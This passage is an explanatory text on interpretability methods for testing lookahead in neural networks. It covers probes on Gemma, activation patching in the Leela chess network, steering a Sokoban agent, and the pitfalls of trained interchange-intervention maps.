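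Sion therefore redesigned the task around matched pairs of worlds. Each path now split in two, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The worlds in a pair differed in which continuation of the unchosen path led to the reward, but the best choice, the text of the chosen path and the list of candidates were the same. In the main version, the changed rules came after the candidates' labels in the prompt. A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the labels' activations were identical in both worlds.

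A decoder that receives only the model's choice and these label activations can't average more than 50%. It has the same information in both worlds and must therefore give the same answer, but the correct answer differs. If it chooses at random, picking one continuation with probability r, its average accuracy is still

½[r + (1 − r)] = ½

Sion scored each world separately, having first planned to count the pairs in which both answers were right. That plan assumed that chance would give 25%, but a decoder that guesses can score 50% if it always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, because it then gets both right or both wrong.

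The probe also received the activations just before the reply. It scored 52.1% (p = 0.18), which is not clear evidence that it could identify the continuation. It scored 75.6% on continuations of the chosen path, so it could read some information of this kind. When the changed rules came before the labels, it scored 70.3% on the unchosen path, but in that version the label activations could also reflect the change.

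Even a score well above 50% in the main version would not have shown lookahead. The bound applies only to decoders without access to the changed rules, and the activations before the reply may contain a copy of those rules. If two tracks in the eight-junction example differ only in the last switch, a decoder without access to that switch can be right only half the time, but an MLP probe on network A would compute the right heading every time. Similarly, a probe on Gemma could itself trace the path, perhaps by working backwards from the reward.

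Despite the score of 52.1%, Gemma may have represented the rejected path at another token, or in a form that a bilinear probe can't decode.

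## Can changing the activations settle whether the network looked ahead?

A probe works outside the network and doesn't affect its behavior. In an intervention, the network's own later layers turn the altered activations into an output, so an intervention seems to avoid the question of whether the network or the probe did the computation.

In the eight-junction example, flipping network B's ninth activation, which stores the final heading, never changes the output, because the output depends only on the first switch. This simple intervention shows that B has the final heading but does not use it, which no probe score could show.

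### Swapping squares in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching to swap activations in Leela, much as the researchers did in the rhyming experiment. They made an altered copy of each puzzle by adding or removing one pawn, or by moving one other piece. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced its activations for a single square at a single layer with those from the altered copy. If the right move became much less likely, the original activations on that square held something Leela needed.

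Many changes to a puzzle would spoil the best move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn that guards the target square. The researchers therefore generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely lowered its probability in the weak network they had used to filter the puzzles. From these they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

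They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, swapping the activations on the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Swapping the activations there lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it always uses the largest of 61 effects.

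Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on an attention head in layer 12 that seems to carry information from the third move's target square to the first move's. When they set the single number that controls this transfer to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

This route matters only for some kinds of puzzle. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 numbers mattered more than the single one. Cruz found that no head had a strong effect when the first three moves all landed on different squares, and that swapping the square of the opponent's reply had no significant direct effect in any group where it was a separate square. Probes could still predict that reply, and Leela may still use it in a way that swapping one square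 doesn't disturb. Jenner and colleagues point out that hiding the opponent's best answer would not make the first move look worse.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Patching the chess network's activations removes information and makes the right move less likely. Bush and colleagues instead tried to put a different plan into their Sokoban agent. Their smallest probes have a list of 32 weights for each label, such as "up" or "never". To make the agent treat a square as having a certain label, they added that label's 32 weights to the square's 32 activations.

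The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route at every step. They also added the weights for one direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

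Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, the researchers added random lists of numbers of about the same overall size. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained / random | Box's route, trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 / 33.7 | 56.2 / 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 72.7 / 30.9 |
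| 3 | 98.8 / 27.8 | 80.6 / 4.1 |

The trained weights worked far better than the random ones in most cases, and the gap was smallest for boxes in layer 1. But for the agent's route, the random weights' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some sets of random weights must have worked quite often. With only two routes, almost any disturbance that keeps the agent from taking the short one may send it down the long one.

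The decoded plans are better evidence. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan switched to the long route within four steps, although the researchers had marked only the start of that route. The agent seems to have worked out the rest itself.

### Future moves or present threats?

A successful intervention shows that the network uses the altered activations, but not what they represent. In the chess puzzle described earlier, White's second move is a rook to h4, and the altered copy differs from the original on h6, which is on the same file. The activations on h4 could change because they record how far a rook on that square could move along the file. That is a fact about the present board, and a rule of thumb for judging sacrifices could depend on it. Swapping the activations on h4 would then worsen Leela's choice of move even if Leela never represented the rook's future move.

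The choice of alterations makes this less likely, because the weak network has presumably learned some simple rules about attacks, yet its output hardly changed. But it can't exclude rules that only a stronger network learns.

Another of Jenner and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain by present threats. They used puzzles that continue beyond the third move and blocked the information leaving that move's target square, but only in heads that link squares by the moves of the relevant piece, such as the rook heads for a rook move. They left intact the link to the square the piece would come from, so that Leela could still take the move into account. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. The piece is not yet on the target square, so the natural explanation is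 that Leela was working out what it would do from there. But the same heads could be carrying present facts about that square along a line to the enemy king.

A sharper test would predict which new move the network should choose, as the Sokoban experiment did. Cruz came closer to this with 609 puzzles that had two promising lines of play. Altering the squares that mattered for one line often led Leela to choose the other. This result is consistent with a network that follows both lines, but a network that compares current threats on different parts of the board might behave the same way.

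The Sokoban result has a similar weakness. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the weights for "never" may partly encode "wall". Adding them to the short route could change the agent's representation of the current board, making the route appear blocked, instead of changing its plan directly. The agent would then have reason to take the other route, though it would still need to find it.

### When the intervention does the computing

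Swapping all of a square's activations is crude, because they probably encode many things. Researchers who want to test for one variable often train a function to find it. They start from an algorithm that the network might be running and choose one of its intermediate values as the variable. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the algorithm on one input, the base, but replace that value with the one from another input, the source. They make the same swap in the network, using the trained function to locate the value, and check whether the two outputs agree. The interchange accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

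To make the swap in the network, they need an *alignment map*, φ, which converts the activations into a new list of numbers and can be reversed. They swap one part of the new list and convert back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(base activations), with the chosen part taken from φ(source activations))

Training adjusts φ to make the network's output agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay frozen, but φ can be as powerful as any probe, and it now affects the activations inside the network.

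Network A, which only copies the eight switches, shows what can go wrong. Its task is to give the heading after the first junction, and an indirect algorithm could also do this. The algorithm would compute the final heading, P, and then work backwards along the track, undoing every reversal from the eighth junction to the second. Its answer would always be correct, and it would use a future state to compute it.

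Let φ be the map that replaces the first activation with P and keeps the other seven. It is reversible because P and the other seven switches determine the first one. Suppose the base has every switch off and the source has only the eighth switch on, so the source has P = 1. Putting that value into the base gives the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and converting back turns the first switch on. Network A then outputs "reversed", as the roundabout algorithm does after the same swap. The network and the algorithm agree for all 65,536 pairs of base and source.

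The interchange accuracy is therefore 100%, even though network A has computed nothing about the final heading and its eighth activation has no effect on its output. The map computed the parity before the swap and undid that computation after it. A linear map could not have done this. With every switch off in the base, the first activation after the swap would be a weighted sum of the source's switches, and no threshold on such a sum gives their parity.

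Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is not a peculiarity of one example. If φ can be any reversible function, they can match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and chess positions are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some list of activations leads to each possible output.
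- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task, so the two agree when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs the map φ so that each input gets its own number in every position of the new list. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Each position then identifies the whole input, so any step of the algorithm can be calculated from it. A swap combines numbers from different inputs, which usually gives a list that no real input would produce. Nothing fixes where φ⁻¹ sends such a list, so the proof sends it to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, the map stores a table of the algorithm's answers and makes the network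 output them.

If Leela meets these assumptions on a set of puzzles, some map would match it perfectly to an algorithm that searches several moves ahead, and another would match it perfectly to a list of rules of thumb. Finding a perfect match with an unrestricted map therefore wouldn't show whether Leela searches ahead or follows rules of thumb.

### Random networks that pass the test

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps, using reversible neural networks. They tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first decides whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other person. The interventions swapped the result of that first decision.

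The four Pythia models tested had from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, the interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they fail the theorem's fifth assumption. In practice, then, the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

Experiments with a known right answer are just as worrying. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to check whether both conditions hold in at least one of two pairs that share a condition. An algorithm can evaluate each pair and then combine the results, or it can check the shared condition separately. They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first method. With a linear map at the relevant layer, the first method had perfect accuracy and the second about 75%. With a nonlinear map,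 the difference almost disappeared.

The complexity of the map was still somewhat informative. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly following the model's progress. Training therefore made the relevant distinction easier to find and change, much as it makes a property easier for a small probe to extract. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

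Testing on new names also helped distinguish the trained model from the random one. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names the maps had been trained on. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the random model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well.

### Less powerful interventions

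The theorem is much less of a problem for the chess and Sokoban experiments. Jenner and colleagues copied activations that Leela produced on another board into the same square and layer, without training a map. Nothing in this procedure can calculate a chess move or learn which change will produce the desired output.

Bush and colleagues used training only to predict labels, not to change the agent's behaviour. For a given label, they added the same 32 numbers to the activations in every level, so the numbers could not contain a route. But the researchers supplied part of the route when they chose which squares to change. The result is therefore better evidence that the agent acts on these labels than that it works them out.

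For researchers who do need a trained map, Sutter and colleagues suggest a linear one if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to study how interchange accuracy rises with the map's complexity, as they do for probes with a Pareto curve, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for starting with linear maps, since it reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that encodes a causally important variable nonlinearly.

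Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but feeds into nothing else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Swapping the combination between "the man" and "the woman" then pushes the verb towards the plural, as if the model based its grammar on gender. The researchers found similar cases in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

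A researcher could make the same mistake with Network B. It never uses its ninth activation, but a linear map could tie that activation to the first one. Swapping in a different final heading would then sometimes change the output, and the researcher might conclude that B looks ahead. Flipping only the ninth activation avoids this, because nothing then links it to the part of the network that controls the output.

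### A solution found and then abandoned

Future moves may not decide what the network plays, even where they affect its calculation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move Leela would choose if it stopped early. They removed the contributions of all layers after a certain point and passed the activations to Leela's own output stage, which requires no trained probe. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. They found 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*, using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues.

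Leela still showed signs of lookahead on the forgotten puzzles. Swapping the activations on the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single number in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles, and in one, its probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Bilinear probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

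In these positions, information linked to the future moves raises the probability of the right first move, but Leela plays a different one. A causal effect on log odds can be large even where Leela's choice doesn't change, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The result also weakens Jenner and colleagues' reason for leaving out the puzzles that Leela fails, because on forgotten puzzles a probe can often predict a move in a line that Leela won't play.

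Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a preference for safe play. In the forgotten puzzles, 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaces the solution with a quiet move. The later layers give more weight to the safety of Leela's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. To test this explanation, they added a fixed vector to the activations at layer 13, so that Leela gave less weight to those threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had missed before and to miss 129 that it had solved.

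Leela's training does not seem to encourage this caution. The network learns to imitate the results of a search program that explores many lines of play. The researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93% of the weight on average.

The steering experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that Leela found each solution and then suppressed it. The same change also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it seems to make Leela more aggressive in general, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices. Some middle layers may also have found the right move simply by favoring checks and captures, since 77% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with a check. Zeroing the single number in layer 12 removed the right move from first place in 30% of the forgotten puzzles where swapping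 had revealed lookahead and the move still came first at the second-to-last layer. In the rest, the move stayed first without that route, either because Leela has other ways to pass the information back or because lookahead was not needed.
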